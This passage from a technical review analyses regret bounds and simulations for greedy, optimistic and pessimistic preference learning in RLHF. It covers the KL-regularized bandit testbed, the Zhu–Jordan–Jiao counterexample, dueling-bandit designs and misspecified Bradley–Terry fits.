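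A wrong rule can thus win the fit only if chance has distorted the average loss by at least γ/4 for some candidate. A standard concentration inequality makes the probability of such a distortion after t rounds at most 2N · exp(−ct), where N is now the number of candidates needed to approximate the class to within γ/32, and c = γ² / [128 · (log K + 2B)²]. These probabilities form a geometric series with a finite sum, and Kang arrives at

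Reg_0(T) ≤ Δ_max · [1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(exp(c) − 1)] for every T,

where Δ_max is the largest possible loss in a round.

A small example shows the mechanism and the size of the constants. Suppose there is one context, η = 1, and the learner knows that the rewards of A, B and C are either 0, 1, 2 (the true values) or 0, 2, 1. The chance that the wrong candidate fits the labels at least as well as the right one is at most the expected square root of their likelihood ratio, which each comparison after the first multiplies by 0.960. The chance of a wrong top choice is therefore at most 1.7 per cent after 100 comparisons and 0.03 per cent after 200, and the total temperature-zero regret is at most about 26. For the same problem, the theorem's formula has γ₀ = 0.136, γ = 0.0025 and c = 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, and gives a bound of about 700 million. Like the bound of Wu and colleagues, the theorem establishes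 the shape of the regret curve, but the curve's height has to be measured by experiment.

Kang proves the same bound for the exact online version of direct preference optimization, which fits the policy without a separate reward model. For a KL-tilted policy, (1/η) · log[π_R(a | x)/π0(a | x)] equals R(x, a) − (1/η) · log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The method's loss on each comparison is therefore the Bradley–Terry loss.

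### What separates the two results

Once the learner has identified the best response, its remaining KL-regularized regret comes from errors in the estimated size of the reward differences. Kang attributes this regret entirely to the policy's randomization, based on the contrast between log T and a constant, but the KL identity shows that this is mistaken. The best KL-tilted policy also randomizes, and a learner whose reward differences are exact has no KL-regularized regret, however random its policy. For example, the estimates 0, 1.2 and 1.6 give the correct ranking, but the regret for the round is 0.038 because the learner puts C only 0.4 ahead of B when the true lead is 1. More data would remove this regret, but less randomization would not, since a learner that always answered with C would have a KL-regularized regret of 0.408 per round.

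An upper bound of order log T does not imply that the regret grows that fast. In the case with two candidate reward functions, a learner that picks the right one knows the reward exactly, so its KL-regularized regret is also bounded. Logarithmic growth is typical of classes in which the reward can vary continuously and the estimate keeps improving without ever becoming exact.

Those are also the classes that the gap condition tends to exclude. Consider a class that contains the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 1 and everything on the straight line between them. The midpoint is 0, 1.5, 1.5, where B and C tie, and the condition rules out ties. More generally, suppose one can move continuously between any two candidates in a class. Under the gap condition, nearby candidates share a top choice, so all the candidates must share one, and the learner knows the best response from the start. The theorem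 is therefore informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list. An ordinary linear class, with coefficients that may take any value in a box around zero, violates the condition.

Contexts raise a similar problem when they fill a connected region and the rewards for a fixed, finite set of responses change continuously with the context. The best response then cannot change from one part of the region to another without a tie in between, so the condition requires the same response to be best everywhere. Kang defends the gap as standard practice in reward modelling, arguing that labels for nearly equal responses are often unreliable and that imperceptible differences can be treated as no difference. This is reasonable for a list of distinct prompts, where ties may not occur.

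A rough calculation suggests that the advantage of the temperature-zero measure can disappear without the gap. Suppose that for small g, a share ρg of contexts has a reward gap below g. After t rounds, the estimate is off by about s = √(c/t), for a constant c. The learner picks the wrong response mainly in contexts with a gap below s, which make up a share ρs, and each such mistake loses at most about s in reward. The expected loss in that round is then about ρs² = ρc/t, so the total over T rounds again grows like log T.

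## A simulation comparing greedy with optimistic learning

To check their logarithmic bound for greedy learning, Wu and colleagues compared a greedy learner with optimistic ones in a small simulation. The greedy learner did almost as well. The simulation's design makes exploration easy for any learner, which affects how far this result supports the theory.

### Building the testbed

Each context x and each response a is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1. The latent reward is

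r(x, a) = x′Wa = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ,

where W is a hidden table of 25 weights. Before the first round, the program draws all the weights uniformly from 0 to 1 and draws six response vectors in the same way. The weights and the responses then stay fixed for the whole run. Each round has six steps.

1. Draw a context uniformly, each of its five numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the estimated reward x′Ŵa of each response, and draw the first response with probability proportional to π0(a) · exp(η x′Ŵa).
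3. Draw the second response from the reference policy π0.
4. Prefer the first response, a, to the second, b, with probability σ(x′W(a − b)).
5. Refit Ŵ by maximum likelihood to all the labels so far.
6. Use the true W to calculate the KL-regularized regret of the policy from step 2, and add it to the total.

Step 6 can be computed exactly within each context, because the regret is (1/η) · KL(π_t ‖ π*), a sum of six terms. A programmer can then average it over a few thousand random contexts. Wu and colleagues repeat the experiment five times and plot the averages and standard deviations.

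Step 5 refits the weights by logistic regression without an intercept, using the 25 products xᵢ(aⱼ − bⱼ) as inputs. Six is the smallest number of responses that lets the comparisons determine all 25 weights, because the differences among n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. For roughly the first two dozen rounds, some choice of weights fits every label perfectly, so the program has to limit or penalize the weights to keep them finite.

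The paper's text does not state how the program does this, which reference policy it uses or what the first estimate is. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* reuses the testbed to measure temperature-zero regret and gives all three: weights confined between 0 and 1, a uniform reference policy and a first estimate of zero. The original program may differ, but the calculations below assume a uniform reference policy.

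### The optimistic rival

Let φ(x, a) be the list of the 25 products xᵢaⱼ, so that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The optimistic learner replaces the estimated reward in step 2 by

x′Ŵa + β · √(v′ Σ_t⁻¹ v), with v = φ(x, a) − φ̄,

where φ̄ is the average feature list under the reference policy. The matrix Σ_t summarizes the data. In its usual form for comparisons, it equals λI + Σ zz′, where z is the difference between the two responses' features in a past round and λ is a small positive constant. Wu and colleagues give no value for λ.

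Suppose λ = 1 and the squared differences in the data add up to 99 along one direction and zero along another. For a v of length 1, the square root is 1/√100 = 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second. With β = 0.5, the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.5, so the learner favours responses that would provide information about the second direction.

The experiment uses β = 0.3 and β = 0.5, with η = 1. All the learners share the other steps, including the second draw from the reference policy.

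Both coefficients are small, so the simulation compares a greedy learner with two learners that are only mildly optimistic. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so in a large sample the standard error of an unrestricted logistic fit is at least twice the square-root term. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore adds at most a quarter of a standard error, whereas a conventional 95 per cent confidence bound adds about two. The confidence width in Wu and colleagues' proof has the coefficient √(4e · log(NT/p)). For 100 candidate rewards, 1,000 rounds and p = 0.05, this is 12.6, which is 25 times the larger coefficient in the experiment.

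### The results

Cumulative regret grew at a similar rate for the greedy learner and both optimistic learners, but the greedy learner's total ended slightly higher. Wu and colleagues connect this difference with the slightly worse constant in the greedy bound. In another experiment, they ran the greedy learner at η = 1, 2 and 3, and it converged each time. They report a similar pattern for a judge whose preferences don't follow any reward.

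These findings appear only as curves. The text does not give the final regret, the standard deviation, the size of the difference between greedy and optimistic learning, or the value of T, the number of rounds. With five runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval around an average extends 1.24 standard deviations in each direction, so a slight difference could easily be due to chance. Giving all the learners the same weights, contexts and random numbers would remove much of this noise.

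Even a real difference would say little about the constant, because an upper bound can't predict which of two learners will do better.

Which learner does better also depends on the experiment. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) compared a greedy learner with the optimistic algorithm K-UCB when both see a noisy reward after each choice. Their problem has three contexts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and they averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds. The greedy learner had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η. The size of the bonus may explain part of the contrast with Wu and colleagues' result. A large bonus makes the learner keep trying responses merely because their rewards are uncertain, and regret is computed for the policy that the bonus has distorted.

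### Rewards outside the theorem's range

The remaining calculations are not in Wu and colleagues' paper, but they follow from its description of the testbed. The proof requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. The paper's appendix describes x′Wa as lying in this range, but it can be as large as 25. It is a sum of 25 products, each with an average of 1/8, so over random draws it has a mean of 3.125, with a standard deviation of 1.26.

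Only reward differences within a context matter, so a high average reward would be harmless by itself, but these differences are also too large. The root-mean-square difference in reward between two responses to the same context is 1.23, while the theorem requires every difference to be at most 1.

In a typical context, the six rewards lie about 1.10, 0.56 and 0.17 above and below their average. The best response then beats the worst with probability σ(2.2) = 0.90, compared with at most 0.73 under the theorem's assumption.

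The logarithmic growth in T still holds, since the same proof works for any bounded range of rewards, but the constant becomes too large to be useful. If reward differences can reach M, replacing one policy by another introduces a factor of exp(2ηM), and converting errors in probability into errors in reward introduces another of up to about 16 · exp(2M). At η = 1 and M = 25, the product exceeds 10^44. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (Chen et al., 2025) proposes an exploration method intended to avoid exponential dependence on the scale of the rewards.

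The mismatch has two opposite effects on the experiment. Larger differences make each label more informative about which response is better, which helps every learner. They also concentrate the policy as a larger η would, so the runs at η = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to about 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6 on the theorem's scale. A greedy learner therefore gets less variety from its own policy than the theorem guarantees at the stated η, which makes the learner's success somewhat more impressive.

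The original program may divide the rewards by 25 without the paper mentioning it. The root-mean-square reward difference would then be 0.049, and at that difference the better response would win 51.2 per cent of comparisons. It would take more than 6,000 direct comparisons of such a pair for the better response's lead to reach two standard errors. The reported convergence fits unscaled rewards better, but only the code could confirm which version was used.

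### A ranking that needs little learning

All the numbers in the testbed are positive, so a response with large coordinates tends to be good in every context. Replacing each xᵢ and each Wᵢⱼ by its average of 1/2 gives the guess

r(x, a) ≈ 1.25 · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅),

which uses neither the context nor any labels. Over random draws of the testbed, this guess accounts for 87 per cent of the average squared reward difference between two responses. At η = 1 the regret is roughly proportional to the squared error, so a learner that adopted the guess and never updated it would avoid most of the regret of the reference policy.

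The learner doesn't start from this guess, but it can find it quickly. The features vary most in the direction the guess describes, so even a few comparisons carry much information about it. The learner then needs the other labels only to correct the sizes of the reward differences and the order of responses with similar coordinate sums. A learner with an optimistic bonus could therefore discover little that a greedy learner would miss.

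Random contexts supply some variety too. Kim and Oh's *Local Anti-Concentration Class* proves that greedy learning works in linear bandits under some context distributions, including uniform ones. The result concerns direct rewards and does not automatically extend to comparisons. In this testbed, the contexts mostly change how strongly one response beats another, and less often which one wins. Drawing the contexts from −1 to 1 would remove the shared ranking, because the average reward difference between any two responses would be zero.

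### Exploration through the reference policy

The second response contributes more to exploration than the contexts do. It is drawn uniformly from six responses, so it differs from the first with probability 5/6, whatever policy produced the first. Even a learner that always drew the same favourite would compare it with each of the other five in one round out of six on average, so it would soon get evidence about a better response.

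This exploration also adds no regret for the poor responses that the reference policy supplies, because the KL-regularized regret counts only the policy that produces the first response. An ordinary bandit learner would incur regret for every such trial.

One can measure how much the reference draw helps by changing the step of Wu and colleagues' proof that costs a factor of exp(2η). That step starts from the expected square of δ(a) − δ(b), where δ is the error in the estimated reward, b comes from the reference policy and a from the intermediate policy that the learner never uses. Let c be a draw from the learner's policy. Then

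δ(a) − δ(b) = [δ(c) − δ(b)] − [δ(c) − δ(a)],

and the square of the left side is at most twice the sum of the squares of the two brackets. The first bracket is the error on a pair that the learner really draws. The second bracket is also such an error if a is the reference draw. The reference policy produces each response with probability 1/6, and no policy can produce a response more than six times as often as that. The expected square is therefore at most 2 + 2 · 6 = 14 times the expected squared error on the learner's own pairs.

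The factor of 14 replaces exp(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1, 55 at η = 2 and 403 at η = 3, and it is the same for any η and any range of rewards. The rest of the bound still includes a single factor of η and the increase from converting probabilities into rewards. So in this testbed the logarithmic guarantee does not depend on the KL-tilted policy exploring, and the simulation can't show whether that policy would explore enough by itself.

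The table shows when the difference would matter in the typical context above, if the learner has already found the best KL-tilted policy.

| η | Chance of drawing the best response from the KL-tilted policy | Chance that the pair differs, second response from π0 | Chance that the pair differs, both responses from the KL-tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
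| 10 | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.009 |

The comparison with optimistic learning uses η = 1, where the KL-tilted policy produces almost as many informative pairs as the reference draw. At η = 10, more than 99 per cent of the pairs from the KL-tilted policy would contain the same response twice.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

The account that Wu and colleagues give of the experiment points to no released code, but later papers supply part of the missing evidence.

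The most direct test is to draw both responses from the learned policy. Kang runs the testbed this way for η up to 3 and still finds that the learner soon identifies the best response, but he measures temperature-zero regret, which ignores errors in the rest of the policy. The missing run would measure Wu and colleagues' KL-regularized regret at higher values of η, where the two sampling rules produce very different data.

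Wang and colleagues did try much higher values, from 0.5 to 2,000. As η rose, the optimistic algorithm eventually overtook the greedy one. They explain that the greedy policy becomes concentrated and may stay on poor responses. Their greedy learner makes one draw per round, from its own policy, so it has no equivalent of the reference draw. If the calculation above is right, adding a uniform reference draw should prevent the learner from getting stuck. The published theory doesn't predict this protection. For Wu and colleagues' sampling rule under the Bradley–Terry model, Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order

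η · exp(2η) · log T · log(N T / p),

which no longer depends on the Eluder dimension but still grows exponentially with η. Running the greedy learner at η = 30, with and without the reference draw, would show whether that growth is real in this testbed.

A concentrated reference policy would weaken the built-in exploration even under the original sampling rule. Suppose π0 gives one response a probability of 0.95 and each of the other five 0.01, and one of the rare responses is the best, with a lead of 1 over the common one. At η = 1 the test would be largely uninformative, because even the best KL-tilted policy seldom uses the rare response. The two become equally likely only at η = log 95, or about 4.6. If a learner at that η wrongly believes that the rare response is worse by 1, its policy produces that response about once in 9,500 draws. If both responses came from the learned policy,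 the learner would see the rare response about once in 5,000 rounds. If the second came from the reference policy instead, it would see the rare response about once in 100 rounds. An informative test therefore requires increasing η along with the concentration of the reference policy.

The same is true of η and the horizon. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives worst-case lower bounds for KL-regularized bandits with K options, direct rewards and T rounds. The bound grows only logarithmically with T while η is below √(T/K). Above roughly that threshold, it is of order √(KT), up to a factor of log K. The second bound requires at least nine options, but as a rough guide, the threshold for six is 13 after 1,000 rounds and 41 after 10,000. It exceeds η = 3 after round 54, so lengthening the published runs would not bring them into the √(KT) regime.

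A longer horizon would still help to identify the shape of the regret curve. Between rounds 100 and 200, a curve proportional to √T grows by 41 per cent and one proportional to (log T)² by 32 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish with five noisy runs. Between rounds 100 and 10,000, the first grows tenfold and the second fourfold, while a curve proportional to log T doubles.

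## Simulations of fixed datasets and of chosen comparisons

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new comparisons to correct its mistakes, while a learner that chooses which pairs to compare might improve on the greedy online loop. In both cases the outcome depends mainly on which responses the judges compare.

### A good fit that leads to a bad choice

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a learner that fits a linear reward to a fixed dataset and then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The learner has no KL penalty, so its loss is the difference in true reward between the best response and the one it gives. The paper constructs a small problem in which the learner keeps failing however large the dataset grows.

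The problem has one context and four responses, a₁ to a₄. Each response has two features, and its reward is θ₁ times the first feature plus θ₂ times the second, with true coefficients θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.1. The paper adds a third feature, which is zero for all four responses. Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 compare a₁ with a₂ and one compares a₂ with a₃. None includes a₄, the best response.

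Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, their many comparisons give a precise estimate of θ₂. But all the evidence about θ₁ comes from the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, so a₂ wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. If a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising with θ₁, so the fitted coefficients reach the paper's limit on their size, where θ₁ is about 1.36. The table shows the resulting estimates, assuming the estimate of θ₂ is exactly right.

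| Response | Features | True reward | Greedy estimate | Pessimistic score, n = 100 | Pessimistic score, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.55 | −1.54 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 | −1.64 |
| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.07 |

The greedy learner picks a₁ and loses 1. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ cannot correct θ₁, so the failure is just as likely in a larger dataset. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1, but they count only some of the failures. Calculated directly, the expected loss tends to 0.27 as n grows.

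Meanwhile, the fit's average squared error on its own dataset falls as n grows. The estimated difference between a₂ and a₃ is wrong by 2.36, but this is only one of n comparisons, so it adds just 5.6/n to the average, or 0.0006 with 10,000 comparisons. A low average error on the collected comparisons therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

### Pessimism and its reference point

A pessimistic learner starts from the same fit. It considers all the coefficients within a confidence region around the estimate, scores each response by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and picks the response with the highest score. For a linear reward the score is

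v′θ̂ − c · √(v′M⁻¹v), with v = φ(a) − φ(ref),

where φ(ref) is the feature vector of a reference point, c sets the width of the confidence region, and M is the sum of zz′ over the dataset, z being the feature difference in a comparison. In practice the learner also adds a small constant to the diagonal of M.

The last two columns of the table use a₃ as the reference point and c = 3, a value chosen for illustration. For a₂, the square root is 1 at any n because only one comparison gives information about θ₁. For a₄, it is 1/√(n − 1) because the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ also measure the difference between a₄ and a₃. With 100 comparisons, the learner cautiously picks a₃ and loses 0.1. With 10,000, it picks a₄ and loses nothing.

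Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated each size 100 times, and measured how much reward each learner lost. As the number of comparisons grew, the fit's error on its own data shrank and the pessimistic learner's loss vanished, but the greedy learner's loss did not. They show these results only as curves. The calculation above suggests that the pessimistic learner gains about 0.27 of reward on average over the greedy baseline once it has enough data to pick a₄, or about 0.17 while it still picks a₃.

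However, the success of pessimism here depends on the reference point. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which in this problem is a₂. Relative to a₂, the responses a₃ and a₄ each carry a penalty of about 3, and a₁ carries almost none. The pessimist therefore picks a₁ or a₂ even when the single informative label is correct, so it loses at least 1 every time, whereas the greedy learner loses that much about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, whose bound grows with the uncertainty of the best response relative to the reference point. Pessimism helps if the data provide a good comparison between the best response and the reference point, but it can do harm otherwise.

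### Coverage and the KL penalty

Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can succeed on a fixed dataset without any pessimism. Their learner fits the reward once to m comparisons and adopts the KL-tilted policy for that fit. If the true reward is one of N candidates, the policy's penalized reward J is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − p, provided that

m ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/p) / ε.

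The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all contexts x and all responses a and b, of

π0(a | x) · π0(b | x) / [μ₁(a | x) · μ₂(b | x)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the frequencies with which responses appear in first and second place in the dataset's pairs. C is large if the reference policy often produces a response that the dataset rarely contains. With perfect coverage (C = 1), 100 candidates, p = 0.05 and η = 1, the theorem requires about 92,000 labels for ε = 0.01. At η = 3 it requires 15 million.

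The theorem doesn't apply to the problem of Zhu and colleagues. If the reference policy can produce a₄, which never appears in the dataset, C is infinite. A KL penalty alone wouldn't prevent the failure either. If the reference policy is uniform and a₂ wins its one comparison, the greedy KL-tilted policy loses 0.60 in penalized reward at η = 1 and 0.07 at η = 0.1. A heavier penalty (smaller η) reduces this loss, but extra comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not.

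The penalty changes which responses the data must cover. Without it, the greedy learner may settle entirely on any response whose reward it overestimates from a few labels, however rare that response is in the data. With it, every policy the learner might adopt stays within a factor of exp(η) of π0. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover the best policy and all the mistaken ones, with a coefficient larger by a factor of at most exp(2η). If judges compared independent draws from a uniform π0 in the four-response problem, half of the comparisons would set a₁ or a₂ against a₃ or a₄. These comparisons would provide the missing evidence about θ₁, and the greedy learner's error would shrink with more data.

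The definition of C multiplies two separate frequencies, which makes sense only if the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Suppose that judges compare A with B half of the time and C with D the other half, in both orders equally often. Each response then takes each of the two positions in a quarter of the comparisons, so the coefficient is 1 for a uniform reference policy. But no comparison links the two pairs. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 predict the same labels as rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, and a learner that chooses the wrong set loses 0.12 at η = 1 however large the dataset is. For real datasets whose pairs were chosen deliberately, C should use the frequency of each pair instead.

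Wu and colleagues simulated only the online loop, so the fixed-data theorem still has no test of its own. One could vary the share of comparisons that link the good responses to the bad ones while keeping the total number of labels constant. In the four-response problem, raising the number of comparisons of a₂ with a₃ from one to 15 would be enough, because a₂ would then win a majority only 2.7 per cent of the time.

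A learner that can add comparisons to an old dataset could aim for that kind of repair. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study this mixed case in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, where the old dataset may be biased and may come from a judge of limited competence. Their algorithm uses posterior sampling, which means it keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and uses random draws from it to decide what to compare next. They report that an approximate version outperformed existing baselines in simulations and on image-generation benchmarks.

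### What counts as a good comparison

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses both responses in each comparison. The best pair to compare depends on whether poor responses count against the learner during learning. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of regret. Average regret is the best reward minus the pair's average reward. Weak regret is the best reward minus the higher reward in the pair. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, comparing B with C gives an average regret of 0.5 and a weak regret of 0.

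COLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to the estimated rewards in proportion to their uncertainty and picks the response with the highest total. It then compares that response with the one most likely to beat it under an optimistic estimate. Its regret grows roughly like √T, and Bengs and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate for this problem, which has no KL penalty, even for weak regret. In their simulations, COLSTIM outperformed existing dueling-bandit algorithms.

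If poor responses cost nothing during learning, only the simple regret matters, that is, the shortfall of the final recommendation. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that this is the right score for collecting labels, since nobody suffers when a paid judge reads two bad answers. Their method chooses all the pairs before any judge sees them:

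1. Take a pool of prompts with several responses to each, and compute the features of every response.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, compute the feature difference z.
3. Give each pair a share w(z) of the labelling budget, chosen to make the largest value of z′V⁻¹z as small as possible, where V = Σ w(z) zz′.
4. Collect labels for the pairs in those proportions.
5. Fit the reward once by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large coefficients.
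6. For each prompt, recommend the response with the highest estimated reward.

The quantity z′V⁻¹z is roughly proportional to the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair, so step 3 makes the least certain difference as certain as the budget allows. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the smallest possible maximum of this quantity equals the number of features if the differences z span all the feature directions. The paper calls step 6 optimistic, but the step is greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty. The method accounts for uncertainty only when choosing pairs.

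In the four-response problem, the optimal design uses half of the labels to compare a₁ with a₃ and half to compare a₂ with a₄. V is then the identity matrix and the largest value is 2. Spreading the labels evenly over all six pairs gives 3, so the optimal design needs a third fewer labels for the same worst-case precision. The lopsided dataset of Zhu and colleagues gives about n + 1, or 1,001 for 1,000 comparisons. Nearly all of the optimal design's improvement over that dataset therefore comes from choosing pairs evenly.

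If there is one prompt and each response has its own free reward parameter, a design fixed in advance cannot beat uniform selection, which is optimal by symmetry. A fixed design can do better only if some feature differences are rarer than others in the pool, as they may well be for answers from a language model.

Scheid and colleagues support their method with bounds on regret, but the main text has no simulation and so reports no measured gain over greedy or uniform selection. With d features and T labels, the method's expected simple regret is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can achieve a better order in the worst case. The constants in the two bounds are far apart. With 16 features and 10,000 labels, the upper bound is 15.6 and the lower bound is 0.0003, while the paper's assumptions already limit the regret to 2. The paper also proves that no rule can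 guarantee a small worst-case regret if prompts arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, because some prompt may involve a feature direction that appears only once, like the single comparison of a₂ with a₃.

### Double Thompson Sampling against uniform selection

*Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (Saxena, Chen and Liu, 2021) compares an adaptive rule with uniform selection. It is aimed at educational experiments in which each student compares two versions of some material. For each pair of versions, the adaptive rule, Double Thompson Sampling, keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one beats the other. In outline, it draws a value from each distribution and picks the version that wins the most comparisons under the draw. It then draws again to find that version's strongest challenger.

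The simulated experiments had three or five versions. Within each condition, the better version won at the same rate in every pair. Judging by the stated effect sizes, that rate was 55, 65 or 75 per cent. In a further condition, the versions did not differ. Saxena and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per condition, each with ten times as many students as a standard test would need to detect the differences with 80 per cent probability. For three versions and the smallest effect, that is roughly 23,500 students per simulation.

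When one version beat all the others, Double Thompson Sampling showed it to almost every student. Uniform selection would show it to two in three students with three versions and two in five with five. Double Thompson Sampling also had lower regret in every condition, but it needed more students to detect differences between versions and produced more false positives when there were no differences. The results on Microsoft data about 136 search-ranking methods followed the same pattern.

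The paper shows the size of the gain only in its figures, but its design implies an upper limit. The two versions in a comparison must differ, so even a learner that has identified the best version has to pair it with a worse one. Regret is the sum of both versions' disadvantages against the best. If there is a single best version and each of the others has a disadvantage of e, the lowest possible regret is e per student, while uniform selection averages 1.33e with three versions and 1.6e with five. In that case, the adaptive rule can reduce regret by at most 25 per cent with three versions and 37.5 per cent with five.

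The test loses statistical power because it treats every pair separately, and once the rule has found a favourite, it seldom compares the other versions with each other. A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model would lose less power, because it can infer the difference between two of the other versions from their results against the favourite. In these simulations that inference would be slightly wrong, because the model requires log-odds to add across pairs, and equal win rates for all pairs violate this.

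### Recovering a whole ranking

In comparative judgement, teachers compare essays in pairs and a statistical model turns their decisions into a ranking. The order of weak essays matters as much as the order of strong ones, so a rule that concentrates on the best would be unsuitable. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, place a probability distribution on the rewards and update it as judgments arrive. Three of their rules choose the next pair by estimating how much one more judgment would change the ranking, reduce the uncertainty about ranks, or separate the estimated rewards relative to their uncertainty. Calculating this exactly would require simulating the distribution again for every possible judgment, so the paper uses a quick approximation.

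Jayasinghe and colleagues scored how closely the estimated ranking matched the true one for different numbers of items, budgets and noise levels. Their Bradley–Terry model generally recovered the ranking more accurately than an earlier Bayesian method that models each pair's preference directly. With low to moderate noise, the best selection rule was a simpler one based on the entropy of pairs, a measure of how uncertain they are. Looking ahead to the separation of rewards gave better rankings only at the highest noise levels. The main comparisons are between active rules and between models, and the paper's summary gives no figure for the gain over uniform or greedy selection.

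In the study's robustness check, replacing 30 per cent of the labels with coin flips had little effect on the ranking at moderate noise. Coin flips move every preference probability towards one half without reversing any preference. A learner needs roughly twice as many labels to make up for them, because the signal falls to 0.7 of its strength and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal (1/0.7² ≈ 2). The small effect therefore suggests that the label budget was already generous, which would also make the choice of pairs matter less.

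Zhu and colleagues simulated judges who rank four or nine responses at once, with 10 to 500 rankings. Fitting the full Plackett–Luce model gave smaller errors in the coefficients than splitting each ranking into pairs, and the advantage was larger for nine responses.

### When directed selection pays

None of these tests compared pair selection with greedy collection, but a calculation can show roughly how greedy collection would perform. Suppose that six responses have nearly equal rewards and the goal is to find which of the top two is better. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated difference in their rewards is about 4/n if every comparison is between these two, and 20/n if pairs are selected uniformly.

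The variance is 24/n for a greedy learner that draws its second response from a uniform reference policy, as in the testbed of Wu and colleagues. This is true while the learner's policy is still nearly uniform, because a sixth of its pairs contain the same response twice, and also once the policy has settled on one of the top two responses, because a sixth of its pairs then compare that response with the other. For a reward difference of 0.5 to equal two standard errors, the learner would need about 64 directed comparisons, 320 uniform ones or 384 greedy ones.

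Directed selection can cut the number of comparisons by a factor of five or six here, and the saving grows with the number of responses. It is worthwhile when labels are expensive, there are many options and the learner needs only the best one. In practice, some of the saving is inevitably lost because the learner must first identify the two contenders. It must also wait for labels before choosing new comparisons. Scheid and colleagues consider feedback after every comparison unrealistic with human judges, but collecting labels in batches is a workable compromise.

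Most of this advantage disappears for a KL-tilted policy with a small or moderate η. Such a policy gives some probability to all six responses, so it depends on all the reward differences, and a learner that compared only the top two would get the rest wrong. Greedy collection spreads its comparisons in roughly the right proportions for this policy. It is sufficient if the reference policy produces the good responses fairly often, and so is a fixed dataset if its pairs also connect those responses to the others. When a feature direction or a good response is rare, a few chosen comparisons help more than many additional draws from the policy.

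## Simulations in which the judge departs from the model

Apart from a few deliberate disturbances, the judges in the simulations so far followed rules that the learner's model could represent. If the judge follows a rule that the model cannot represent, a Bradley–Terry fit still converges as the data grow, but its limit depends on which pairs the judge compared.

### The limit of a misspecified fit

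For each pair, the expected log-loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true preference probability, p(a ≻ b), and the fitted one, as in Kang's proof. Adding up over pairs gives

expected loss = constant + Σ w(a, b) · KL(p(a ≻ b) ‖ σ(R(a) − R(b))),

where w(a, b) is the share of comparisons that involve a and b. If some rewards reproduce all the true probabilities, every divergence can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the fit has to make errors somewhere, and it makes smaller ones on the pairs that appear often.

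In a perfect cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. If the three pairs appear equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The fit matches each response's number of wins, so all three fitted rewards are equal and the fit predicts 0.5 for every pair. Each prediction is off by 40 percentage points, however much data is used.

If 80 per cent of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10 per cent are between each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards become 0.78 for A, 0 for C and −0.78 for B. A ranks first even though C beats it nine times out of ten, and moving the 80 per cent to a different pair can make B or C rank first instead. If the judge never compares C with A, the fit reproduces the other two pairs' probabilities exactly but predicts that A beats C with probability 0.988, when the true figure is 0.1. The data cannot reveal this error because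 they contain no comparisons between A and C.

A different fitting method can remove the dependence on frequencies. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates the log-odds for every pair, averaged over the two orders of presentation, and then fits the differences between rewards to these log-odds by unweighted least squares. With K responses, each response's reward is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by K. In the cycle, each response's log-odds are 2.20 and −2.20, so all rewards are zero however often each pair appears. However, the method needs an estimate for every pair, including those that judges rarely see.

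### When comparison data fit the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive the weighted formula above and also ask which datasets a Bradley–Terry model can represent. They start from the joint distribution of winners and losers. A model fits it if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(a wins, b loses) / P(b wins, a loses) = h(a) / h(b)

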